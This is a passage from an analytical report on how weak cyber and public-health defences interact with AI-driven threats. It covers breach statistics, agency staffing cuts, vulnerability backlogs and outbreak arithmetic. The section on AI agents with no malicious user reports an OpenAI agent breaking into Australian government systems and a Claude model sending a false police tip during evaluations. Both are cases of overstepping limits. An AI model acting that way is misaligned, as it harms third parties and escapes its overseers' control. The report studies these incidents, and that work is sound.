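| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October (1st to 16th) | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found that attackers were searching public web systems exhaustively, entering wherever they found an opening and taking personal data within a fairly short time. The office thinks AI probably played a part in these attacks.

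The number of break-ins may have grown less than the number of reports. A company and its contractor may both report the same event, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. Companies have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the report dates show when they found it, not when it happened. A minister spoke publicly about the leaks on 6 October and the government warned businesses on the 9th, which may have led some to look for older intrusions.

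Even so, these effects would have to be very large to explain a fivefold rise in the daily rate in one month. The totals are strong evidence that attacks increased, but they contain no answers to the three questions for individual break-ins, so they are only weak evidence about how skilled the attackers were.

### AI agents with no malicious user

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. The agent sent instructions through the portal's public reporting page and the server ran them, with no private account or password needed (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). The agent also reached three other government systems. It opened both public and non-public files in the Medicare portal (Coker,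 *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026), though the prime minister said it was not believed to have seen personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

This took more skill than guessing a password, but an ordinary safeguard would have blocked this route. The server should have treated whatever a visitor typed as data and never as a command, which is one of the oldest rules of web security. OpenAI also had nothing in place to keep the agent away from a foreign government's computers.

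Most of the similar cases were simpler. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models on real websites. In the Philadelphia case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the company's smallest line, sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. It only had to fill in a form, with no break-in. A tip line has to accept messages from strangers, so the police could not restrict who used it. Their sorting worked, since the tip ended up marked as spam. The useful safeguard was at Anthropic, which later cut off live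 internet access for all its internal evaluations. One false tip does little harm, but if each takes five minutes to check, a thousand would take up about two weeks of a detective's working time.

Both incidents went unreported for months. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done, and then nearly four weeks to email a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The government took another five days to tell its signals intelligence agency, which handles cyber defence. In Philadelphia, detecting and reporting the tip took two months, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

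The delays are better evidence of weak defences than the break-ins are, because they measure a defender's speed directly. Australia learned of the intrusion 84 days late, and only because OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, reported it, which a criminal would not have done. Checking an inbox once a day is also slow when some attackers gain privileged access in under three hours. But an agent that damages nothing gives the victim little to notice, and the longest part of the delay was at OpenAI, which had the records. OpenAI stayed silent for four weeks partly because it wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Changing that policy is much quicker than building a team that notices quiet intrusions.

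### Old gaps and missing comparisons

The timing of the 2026 attacks suggests that most of these gaps were old, rather than signs that defences had declined. In late September, Martin reported that nobody had seen attacks rise to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. Within weeks, Japan's reports had jumped. Defences do not usually become five times worse in a month, but a free attack tool can spread that quickly. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, similarly attributed the rise to attackers finding and using at scale the weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated. The agency's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap". On this evidence, modest attackers succeeded because defences were already weak, not because they had recently become weaker. Whether staffing and patching have declined is a separate question.

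Another problem is that almost all the known cases are successes. Investigators of a successful attack nearly always find some safeguard missing, because few organisations have them all. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 organisations suffer a break-in, and 18 of those 20 had no second proof of identity at log-in. Whether that safeguard appears to matter depends on how many of the 1,000 lacked it. If 300 did, then 6% of them suffered a break-in, compared with 0.3% of the rest, and the safeguard looks very valuable. If 900 did, the rate is 2% in both groups and the safeguard made no visible difference. This is why the Amazon case, which includes failed attacks, is more informative than a long list of break-ins.

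Many of the attackers who matter most are also not modest. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believed about three-quarters had links to states. As Aliquippa showed, a state's involvement is weak evidence of how difficult an attack was. But a defender who prepares only for amateurs would be unprepared for most of the attackers behind these incidents.

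Some apparent attacks are not attacks. In November 2026 a string of failures disrupted Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks as the FBI was issuing its alert about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting them.

### From many small successes to one very large one

None of these incidents came close to a global catastrophe. Some argue that they could lead to one because far more important systems have the same neglected gaps, and enough attempts will eventually reach one of those systems. But many break-ins at separate organisations do not amount to a single disaster unless something connects them.

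NotPetya is the standard example of such a connection. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The software spread on its own and soon reached computers outside Ukraine, crippling the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, about seven times the marker for a national-level event.

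NotPetya's attackers were among the most skilled in the world, so it is not an example of modest attackers succeeding. Some of the missing safeguards were ordinary, though. Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw three months earlier, and Ukrainian police said that the maker of M.E.Doc had ignored warnings about its security. But installing the fix would not have been enough, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter fully updated ones. Companies also needed barriers inside their networks.

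Weak defences can let an attack spread further even when the attacker is no more capable. Suppose each infected company has trusted connections to ten others, and 8% of companies have the gaps that the malicious software exploits. Each infection then causes 0.8 more on average, and an outbreak that starts at one company reaches an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 companies. If the attacker is the same but 12% of companies have the gaps, each infection causes 1.2 more on average, and about one outbreak in three keeps growing until it runs short of vulnerable companies.

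Neither the 8% nor the ten connections can be worked out from a count of break-ins, but the Japanese figures give some indication because they include the size of each breach. Among reports where the size is known, 1.7% involved more than a million people from April to September, and 3.5% did in the first half of October. If breaches of every size had increased at the same rate, there would have been about 10 such reports in that half-month instead of 22. This suggests that large breaches were increasing faster than small ones, though 22 is a small number and some of the reports may describe the same event.

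Attackers have also used Artex at least once to try to spread through a supplier. According to the FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers compromised the backup service of ConnectWise, an IT management company, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, so this is another case where the attacker able to reach many systems was a skilled one.

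The attacker in Amazon's report could not repair a failed attack, let alone write software that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did. But AI models that can do this work will get cheaper. Criminals who want money also have a reason to avoid uncontrolled damage. Within days of the petrol shortages, DarkSide announced that it was closing, after losing access to its servers.

Change Healthcare is a more worrying precedent for modest attackers, because the attack did not have to spread. So many hospitals and pharmacies depended on one company that locking its computers was enough to disrupt payments across the country. An attacker who wants to do that kind of harm needs a stolen password and the right target, and even a target this important had a remote-access portal that required only a password. But UnitedHealth's $3 billion loss was a tenth of the cost of the mildest loss-of-control scenario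 that Stix and colleagues priced, and hospitals could keep treating patients while they waited to be paid.

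## Are cyber defences getting weaker?

Parts of the American government's cyber defences have weakened in absolute terms since the start of 2025, because they have lost staff, money and services. It is unclear how much less safe this has made anyone. There is stronger evidence that defences have weakened relative to attackers, since AI now finds software flaws much faster than most organisations can fix them. But AI also helps repair software, and some defenders are probably better protected than they were two years ago.

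### The agency that lost a third of its staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the American government's civilian networks. It also advises the companies and local authorities that run power grids, hospitals and waterworks, usually for free. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reports that the agency lost about 1,000 people to buyouts, early retirement and layoffs in the first half of 2025, which left around 2,200. That count came from an employee and excludes contractors, many of whom also left.

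CISA had become unpopular with many Republicans after the 2020 election, when it worked with technology companies against online misinformation and its director vouched for the result. The administration's official reasons for shrinking the agency are mostly to narrow its focus and cut waste. It argues in its budget documents that states should handle school safety and bombing prevention, that cheaper contracts and better technology can make some of the spending unnecessary, and that 301 of the posts it wants to abolish are vacant and not "mission-critical".

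Critics think the damage to CISA is severe, but the agency still seems to function. In August 2026 it published lessons from simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations, as Bennet (2026) reported in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, and it was still issuing warnings about AI-assisted attacks in the autumn. James Lewis, a researcher who helped to shape earlier American cyber policy, seems to have overstated the damage when he told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that the agency no longer functioned.

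CISA does offer less help than before. Also in August, it told its regional staff to stop carrying out six kinds of free assessment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In each, an adviser took the people running a service through a questionnaire and helped them produce a report recommending improvements. One assessment looked at whether they could contain ransomware, and another at their dependence on suppliers. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the questionnaires overlapped with the agency's list of performance goals, which has its own questionnaire and would give better national data. Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's cyber security division, disagreed, saying the goals help an organisation decide where to focus, while the assessments measured where it stood.

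Greene's distinction is reasonable, but Security Magazine points out that it is unclear how many operators used the assessments or what difference they made. The software behind them is also free, and older versions still contain all six, so an operator with a good engineer can work through them alone. The loss mainly affects operators without one.

The president's budget request for 2027 would go further. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would cut $386 million and 867 posts from CISA, including 71 of the field advisers who help utilities and local governments. It would also pay for about 240 fewer penetration tests, in which experts try to break into an organisation, with its permission, to find its weaknesses. CISA describes this as a 60% reduction, which implies a fall from about 400 tests to 160. The request would also add 50 junior coordinators to work with the states and $66 million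 for a programme that protects federal networks. Congress may not agree to any of this. It reduced the previous year's proposed cut from $495 million to about $300 million, and in January 2026 lawmakers told CISA to spend some of its money on expanding its workforce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

### Hiring again

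The administration has since changed direction. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, described CISA as "about half-staffed" and promised to fill about 600 jobs there. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*).

The administration's plan to hire 600 people can be reconciled with its plan to abolish 867 posts, though critics find the combination odd. The budget counts posts, and many are empty. The request would leave 2,865 posts. If the agency still has about 2,200 staff, hiring 600 would bring it to about 2,800, which is under that ceiling but some 400 fewer than at the start of 2025. If 2,200 people are half of what the agency needs, as Mullin's remark suggests, then it needs about 4,400, far more than it had at the start of 2025 or could employ under the new budget.

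Mullin told Congress that rebuilding CISA would take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a new director. The agency has had no confirmed director for almost two years. The latest nominee, Michael LoSapio, had a hearing on 19 November 2026, but a Democratic and a Republican senator plan to delay the vote because of his remarks about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). On Mullin's timetable, CISA would not be rebuilt before the end of 2027.

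Nobody has shown what all this has done to security. In August a group of Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), they acknowledged that "little is known" about how the losses have affected CISA's programmes and services. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that the GAO was still deciding whether to take up the request. The best evidence so far is anecdotal. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that the agency had become less responsive. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that LoSapio promised senators an analysis of the gaps but would not comment on the agency's current state while still outside it.

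CISA lost a third of its staff, but the loss of protection may be smaller or larger than that, depending on who left. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* notes that observers disagreed about how well CISA's partnerships with industry worked, and that some had attracted little interest. If the cuts fell on those partnerships, the loss is small. If the people who left were those whom utility managers knew and would call in an emergency, the loss could be larger than a third. The autumn's rise in attacks does not show how much the cuts mattered, because attacks also rose in Britain and Japan, where no national agency had lost a third of its staff.

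### Less help for states and towns

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a membership group run by a non-profit, used to warn American towns and school districts about attacks. Federal funding made membership free for more than 20 years but stopped on 30 September 2025. CISA (2025) described this as the planned end of an agreement and pointed local governments to its own free scans, advisers and grants.

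The group then had to charge fees. Eight months later its membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, a loss of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure also cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it judged the service poor value. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has drafted a bill to restore the federal money.

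The 70% figure probably exaggerates the loss. The group began by removing non-paying members that used few of its services, and its sensor network shrank only slightly. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the group, judges the effect on its threat intelligence to be minimal in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. The Center is not neutral, but the sensor figures support its judgement. Still, the intelligence doesn't help towns that no longer receive it, and small towns were the least able to produce their own.

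The future of the federal grants that CISA recommended is also uncertain. A $1 billion programme for state and local cyber security began in 2021, and Congress later extended its authority only to September 2026. In May, Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026) reported that the House had voted to renew it for ten years, while a Senate bill would renew it for one. Demand for grants far exceeds the money available. WaTech (2026), Washington State's technology agency, received over 200 applications for its latest $5.35 million, which is less than $27,000 per application.

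Defences can also weaken when the laws behind them lapse. A 2015 law protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. It has lapsed twice since its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and the second time the grant programme's authority lapsed too, according to MeriTalk's *Partial Shutdown Aftermath*. A stopgap measure now keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026.

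The administration wants a simple extension of the information-sharing law, so this weakness is not a result of its cuts. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, attributes the deadlock to Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The House has put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill, but the Senate has not. Companies can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers have more reason to object. A delay of a few days matters more when attackers need only hours.

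### Britain's older shortage

Britain is also short of cyber security staff, though for different reasons. In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that one in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24. Reviewers had found serious gaps in basic protections across 58 critical systems, and departments were using at least 228 outdated systems. In January 2026 the government announced an action plan backed by more than £210 million.

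British capacity may therefore be growing from a low level, but the workload has grown too. The NCSC dealt with 204 attacks of national significance in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Britain is somewhere between never having built its defences and falling behind the threat, whereas CISA's capacity has clearly declined in absolute terms. The result may be the same for a hospital that can't get help, but the United States can try to rehire people who already know the work, while Britain has to recruit for posts it has struggled to fill for years.

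### More flaws than people can fix

When researchers or companies find a flaw in published software, they normally add it to an international list. By mid-November 2026 the list had gained over 100,000 flaws that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, about the same share as before.

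Attackers are using roughly twice as many flaws as in 2025, because the total number of flaws has grown while the share they exploit has held steady at 1.4%. The 2025 total was below 50,000, so 1.4% of it was fewer than 700 flaws. So far in 2026, the same percentage comes to more than 1,400.

The share of listed flaws that attackers exploit has not fallen, as it should have if AI tools had filled the list with trivial faults. The share for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws researchers found in October. However, twice as many exploited flaws does not mean twice as many break-ins, because one flaw in a popular firewall can let attackers into thousands of networks, and weak passwords are not on the list.

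Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The fixes protect anyone who installs them promptly, but they can also expose those who don't, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaws. Microsoft combines many fixes into each update, so customers don't have 1,400 separate updates to install, but they do have to check that a much larger update won't break anything they depend on.

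Sorting the dangerous flaws from the rest has also become harder. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to the basic entry for each flaw, and many security teams use these to decide what to fix first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April 2026 it stopped trying to cover every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to those in software that is critical or used by the federal government. The decline is almost entirely relative, since the staff had never processed more flaws. The new priorities are sensible because attackers exploit only 1.4% of flaws, but a flaw that seems unimportant when it arrives may now wait a long time for a score.

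### Found but not fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, access to its Mythos model so that they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The model found many flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

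On those figures, about 4% of the flaws have a recorded fix. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have made fixes that the ledger does not yet show. But even with five times as many fixes, about 4,000 flaws would remain open. Anyone with a comparable model could find many of them.

Volunteers maintain much of this software in their spare time. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because people were sending in so many worthless reports written by AI. Fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 described a real flaw, down from more than one in seven in earlier years.

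By the spring the reports had improved, which in one respect added to the maintainers' work, because they have to fix a real flaw but can reject a false report. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. The number of reports had grown at least tenfold, and as in the earlier queue example, even a small increase makes a team much slower when it is already close to its limit.

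Software fixes also protect an organisation only once they are installed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to do so was 43 days. The share could have fallen because there were more flaws to fix, even if organisations did as much work as before. For example, an organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next would have gone from 38% to 26%.

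Attackers have become much faster over the same period. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, measures the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack that uses the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix is exposed for more than five weeks if attackers begin to use the flaw after five days. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* put the average at about minus seven days, so attackers started, on average, about a week before the fix came out. Installing updates faster can't stop attacks that start before the fix is released, so an organisation has to rely on noticing the intruder or limiting where the intruder can go. The average excludes the great majority of flaws, which attackers ignore.

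### AI as a repairer

AI can already write many of the fixes. In August 2025, seven automated systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, searching large open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of those, or about 80%, at an average cost of around $152 per task. Models have improved a great deal since then.

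The gap between 80% in the competition and about 4% in the Glasswing ledger is probably due to the extra work that real-world repairs require, not the quality of the AI. In the competition, a repair counted once it passed the organisers' tests. In the real world, a maintainer has to read it, make sure it breaks nothing else and publish a new version, and then thousands of organisations have to repeat some of that checking. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. They conclude that AI has so far made finding flaws much easier than patching them. Checking repairs carefully is reasonable, and a better model does not remove the need for it unless people can trust its work without reading every line.

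Mathematical proof is one way to earn that trust. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. A separate program checks each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with seL4, a small operating system core that took people 20 person-years to verify.

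Many of the errors that such proofs can rule out are serious. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do one thing at a time. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year came from memory errors. Unlike a patch, a proof rules out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers, so no attacker can find one there, however capable their model is. If this spreads to the software that everyone depends on, it could permanently reduce the work of fixing flaws instead of helping people keep up with it.

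But 123 libraries are a tiny fraction of the open-source software in use, and a proof covers only the properties somebody chose to state. Even a perfectly verified program will let in anyone who has the password. The attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 needed no software flaw, so these proofs would not have stopped that campaign.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shift in the balance between attackers and defenders as significant but hard to measure. It forecasts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and could strengthen defenders later, if they invest and work together. The figures for 2026 fit the near-term forecast. The competition and the proofs make the later improvement in defence plausible, though its timing depends on how quickly people can check and install what AI produces.

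### Who gains and who falls behind

Defenders who control their own code and have the staff to use AI on it gain the most. Microsoft, for example, can search for flaws, write the fixes and send them out itself. Its customers benefit too if their machines update automatically, as most phones and many office computers now do. For organisations that rent their software from a large cloud provider, the provider often installs the fixes, though its failures affect them too.

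Volunteer maintainers are in a worse position. They receive better information about their software than ever before, but acting on it takes work. A project as prominent as Linux can recruit help, but others may have only one maintainer and a growing list of real flaws. Everyone who uses the software remains at risk until those flaws are fixed.

Small utilities, rural hospitals and town governments are losing ground on both counts. Their load is rising along with everyone else's, and in the United States they also relied most on the free assessments, warnings and grants. Lewis described small waterworks with about a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cyber security in their spare time. These waterworks cannot write a fix for a supplier's product, and they may be unable to restart a pump controller whenever an update arrives.

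A powerful model would not be enough on its own. A hospital also needs people who can supervise it and fit it into the hospital's systems without interrupting care, as Ee and Kraprayoon argue, and security companies have little reason to design products for small customers with unusual equipment. But an American health research agency is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and is testing the tools on digital copies of hospital networks.

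Average security could still improve, but that would not protect poorly defended places from attackers who look for the weakest target. Restricting the strongest models gives them some time, but freely downloadable models have tended to catch up in about eight months, and training skilled security staff can take years.

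## What happens when public health or political institutions are weak?

Infections multiply, unlike unfixed software flaws, so a health service that responds late has far more to do than one that responds early. Political institutions protect a country largely because judges, officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out an illegal order, and AI could make some of those people unnecessary. There are far fewer cases of AI exploiting weak defences in public health and politics than in cyber security, so more of the argument rests on arithmetic and on events in which AI played no part.

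### How a slightly weaker response lets an outbreak grow

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose a disease has an R of 3 if nobody tries to control it. Isolation that prevents 70% of transmission lowers R to 0.9 (3 × 0.3), but isolation that prevents 60% lowers it only to 1.2 (3 × 0.4), so the outbreak keeps growing.

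An outbreak that starts with 100 cases has about 35 cases in its tenth generation if R is 0.9 and about 619 if R is 1.2, where each generation is the people infected by the one before. The first outbreak ends after about 1,000 cases in total, while the second keeps growing until people change their behaviour, become immune or get a vaccine.

The stronger service can stop any disease with an uncontrolled R below about 3.3, while the weaker one can stop only those below 2.5. The managers of the weaker service might still think its performance had slipped only a little, because it prevents six-sevenths as much transmission as the stronger one.

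Slow detection can do even more damage. If cases double every four days, finding the outbreak 20 days later means five more doublings, or 32 times as many cases, which can overwhelm the isolation effort. Suppose the service has enough staff to handle 150 cases per generation. If it finds the outbreak at 100 cases, it can handle all of them, and R is 0.9. If it finds the outbreak 20 days later, at 3,200 cases, it can handle fewer than 5% of them, and R is about 2.9.

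Real outbreaks are less regular than this. A few patients often cause most of the infections, so many small outbreaks die out by chance even when R is above 1. Frightened people also start avoiding each other before any official tells them to.

### An outbreak that nobody noticed for months

In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. The outbreak was natural, and it shows how much harm a slow response can do. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) dates the earliest documented symptoms to 24 April and the laboratory's detection of an unusual Ebola virus to 14 May, 20 days later.

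The virus had probably been spreading for much longer. In August the World Health Organization (WHO) said that genetic sequencing put the start in February (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and early tests looked for the more common type of Ebola. The Congolese Red Cross reported that fear had been widespread around the town of Mongbwalu since 30 March, after a series of deaths (allAfrica, 2026, *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*). Nobody has confirmed that Ebola caused those deaths.

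Congo had 1,000 confirmed cases by 24 June and 4,200 by 10 August, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, so the total was doubling about every 23 days. At that pace, a 20-day delay nearly doubles the number of cases, and undetected spread from the second half of February to mid-May would multiply it by 10 to 15. These figures are rough, because confirmed cases also rise when laboratories do more testing.

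WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%, but these figures leave out contacts nobody had identified. In August, 60% to 70% of new cases were people health workers had not been monitoring.

The same virus reached Uganda, which had recorded only 20 cases and two deaths by mid-July, with no new cases since 21 June, according to *The cost of blind spots*. Comparing the two countries is the closest thing to a test of how much a country's defences matter, but the comparison is not fair because Uganda's cases were linked to travellers and most of its response took place after Congo had identified the virus. Congo's health teams also had to deal with rebel threats, displaced people and strikes by unpaid staff. They had plenty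 of experience with Ebola, so the main weakness may have been the state's limited control of the area.

*The cost of blind spots* argues that the 2025 closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, weakened outbreak detection around the world. This is plausible, because USAID paid for disease surveillance in many poor countries. But late detection alone does not prove that the closure was responsible. The West African Ebola outbreak began in December 2013 and was not declared until March 2014, when USAID was still operating. To measure the closure's effect, researchers would need to compare detection times before and after it in similar places.

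### Known diseases and new ones

Congo had a vaccine, treatments and tests for the common Ebola virus, but this outbreak involved a rarer relative called Bundibugyo. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* warns that doctors cannot assume the existing vaccine and antibody treatments will work as well against it. The existing test may have done harm, because a negative result could suggest that a patient did not have any form of Ebola.

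Stockpiled vaccines, tests for a single virus and immunity from past vaccination mainly protect against diseases scientists already know. Against a new disease, a country depends on clinicians who report unexplained deaths, laboratories that can identify an unexpected virus, and people who can trace contacts and isolate patients. It also needs a way to develop vaccines quickly. In November, almost six months after Congo declared the outbreak, expert groups recommended trials of two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). Until a vaccine works, containing an outbreak requires other ways to keep R, the average number of people each patient infects, below 1.

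### American public health since 2025

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, has lost about a quarter of its staff. Its workforce fell 24%, from 12,820 employees in 2024 to 9,769, even after the government reversed a few hundred layoffs, according to official personnel data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* puts the fall at 26.7% between September 2024 and February 2026. By comparison, the workforce at 22 large federal agencies fell by just over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

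When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the CDC, announced its main round of cuts in March 2025, it said they would save money and return the CDC to its core work of preparing for and responding to epidemics. Some of the evidence fits that aim. A union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) identifies about 50 programmes, including work on smoking, epilepsy, sickle cell disease and Alzheimer's, that still have money from Congress but few people to run them. Losing these programmes could seriously harm patients but would do little to help a new virus spread.

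The CDC can also still investigate outbreaks. On 11 June, less than four weeks after Congo declared its outbreak, CDC researchers published a reconstruction of how it began. As at CISA, the fall in total staff is a poor measure of lost protection. International preparedness rankings are not much better, since the best-known one put the United States first shortly before COVID-19. The loss of protection depends on how many laboratory scientists and outbreak investigators left, and whether the rest could cope with two emergencies at once.

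Rebuilding has been slow. The union counted 95 new hires at the CDC between January and July 2026, about one for every six people the CDC had laid off or put on leave. HHS replied that the agency was still meeting its critical responsibilities and hiring strategically. In October the CDC's leaders told staff that a hiring plan was nearly finished, but employees had heard similar messages since March (Heckman, 2026, *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*).

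Cuts to vaccine research may matter more for a new disease. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can change the instructions quickly. In 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

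HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer vaccines that keep working as viruses change. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade within months, but the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death. The official reason also leaves out speed, the main advantage of mRNA vaccines against a new disease. A few contracts in their final stages will continue, and private companies can still develop mRNA vaccines with their own money.

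Defences against known diseases are under strain too. American measles cases had passed 4,000 by October 2026, with infections in 45 states, according to ABC News, although an effective vaccine has existed for decades. People who refuse the measles vaccine because they distrust health officials may also refuse a vaccine against a new virus or ignore advice to isolate. The measles figures are only indirect evidence of how the country would handle a new virus, however, because hardly anyone would be immune to it.

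International support has also shrunk. The United States left WHO in January 2026, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform. WHO had already said it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by the middle of the year.

### Most biological attackers never get that far

The main objection to treating weak public health as an AI risk is that practical obstacles still stop most people who want to carry out a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with several trained scientists, made repeated attempts in the 1990s, but investigators confirmed no infections. A weak health service affects only what happens after an outbreak has begun, so it does not remove those obstacles.

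Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 attempts to start an outbreak succeeds, and that one outbreak in ten becomes a catastrophe with a strong health service, compared with one in two with a weak one. The chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000 with the strong service and 1 in 2,000 with the weak one. If AI raises the success rate to one attempt in 100, those chances become 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. In this example, AI increases the risk tenfold and weak public health increases it fivefold.

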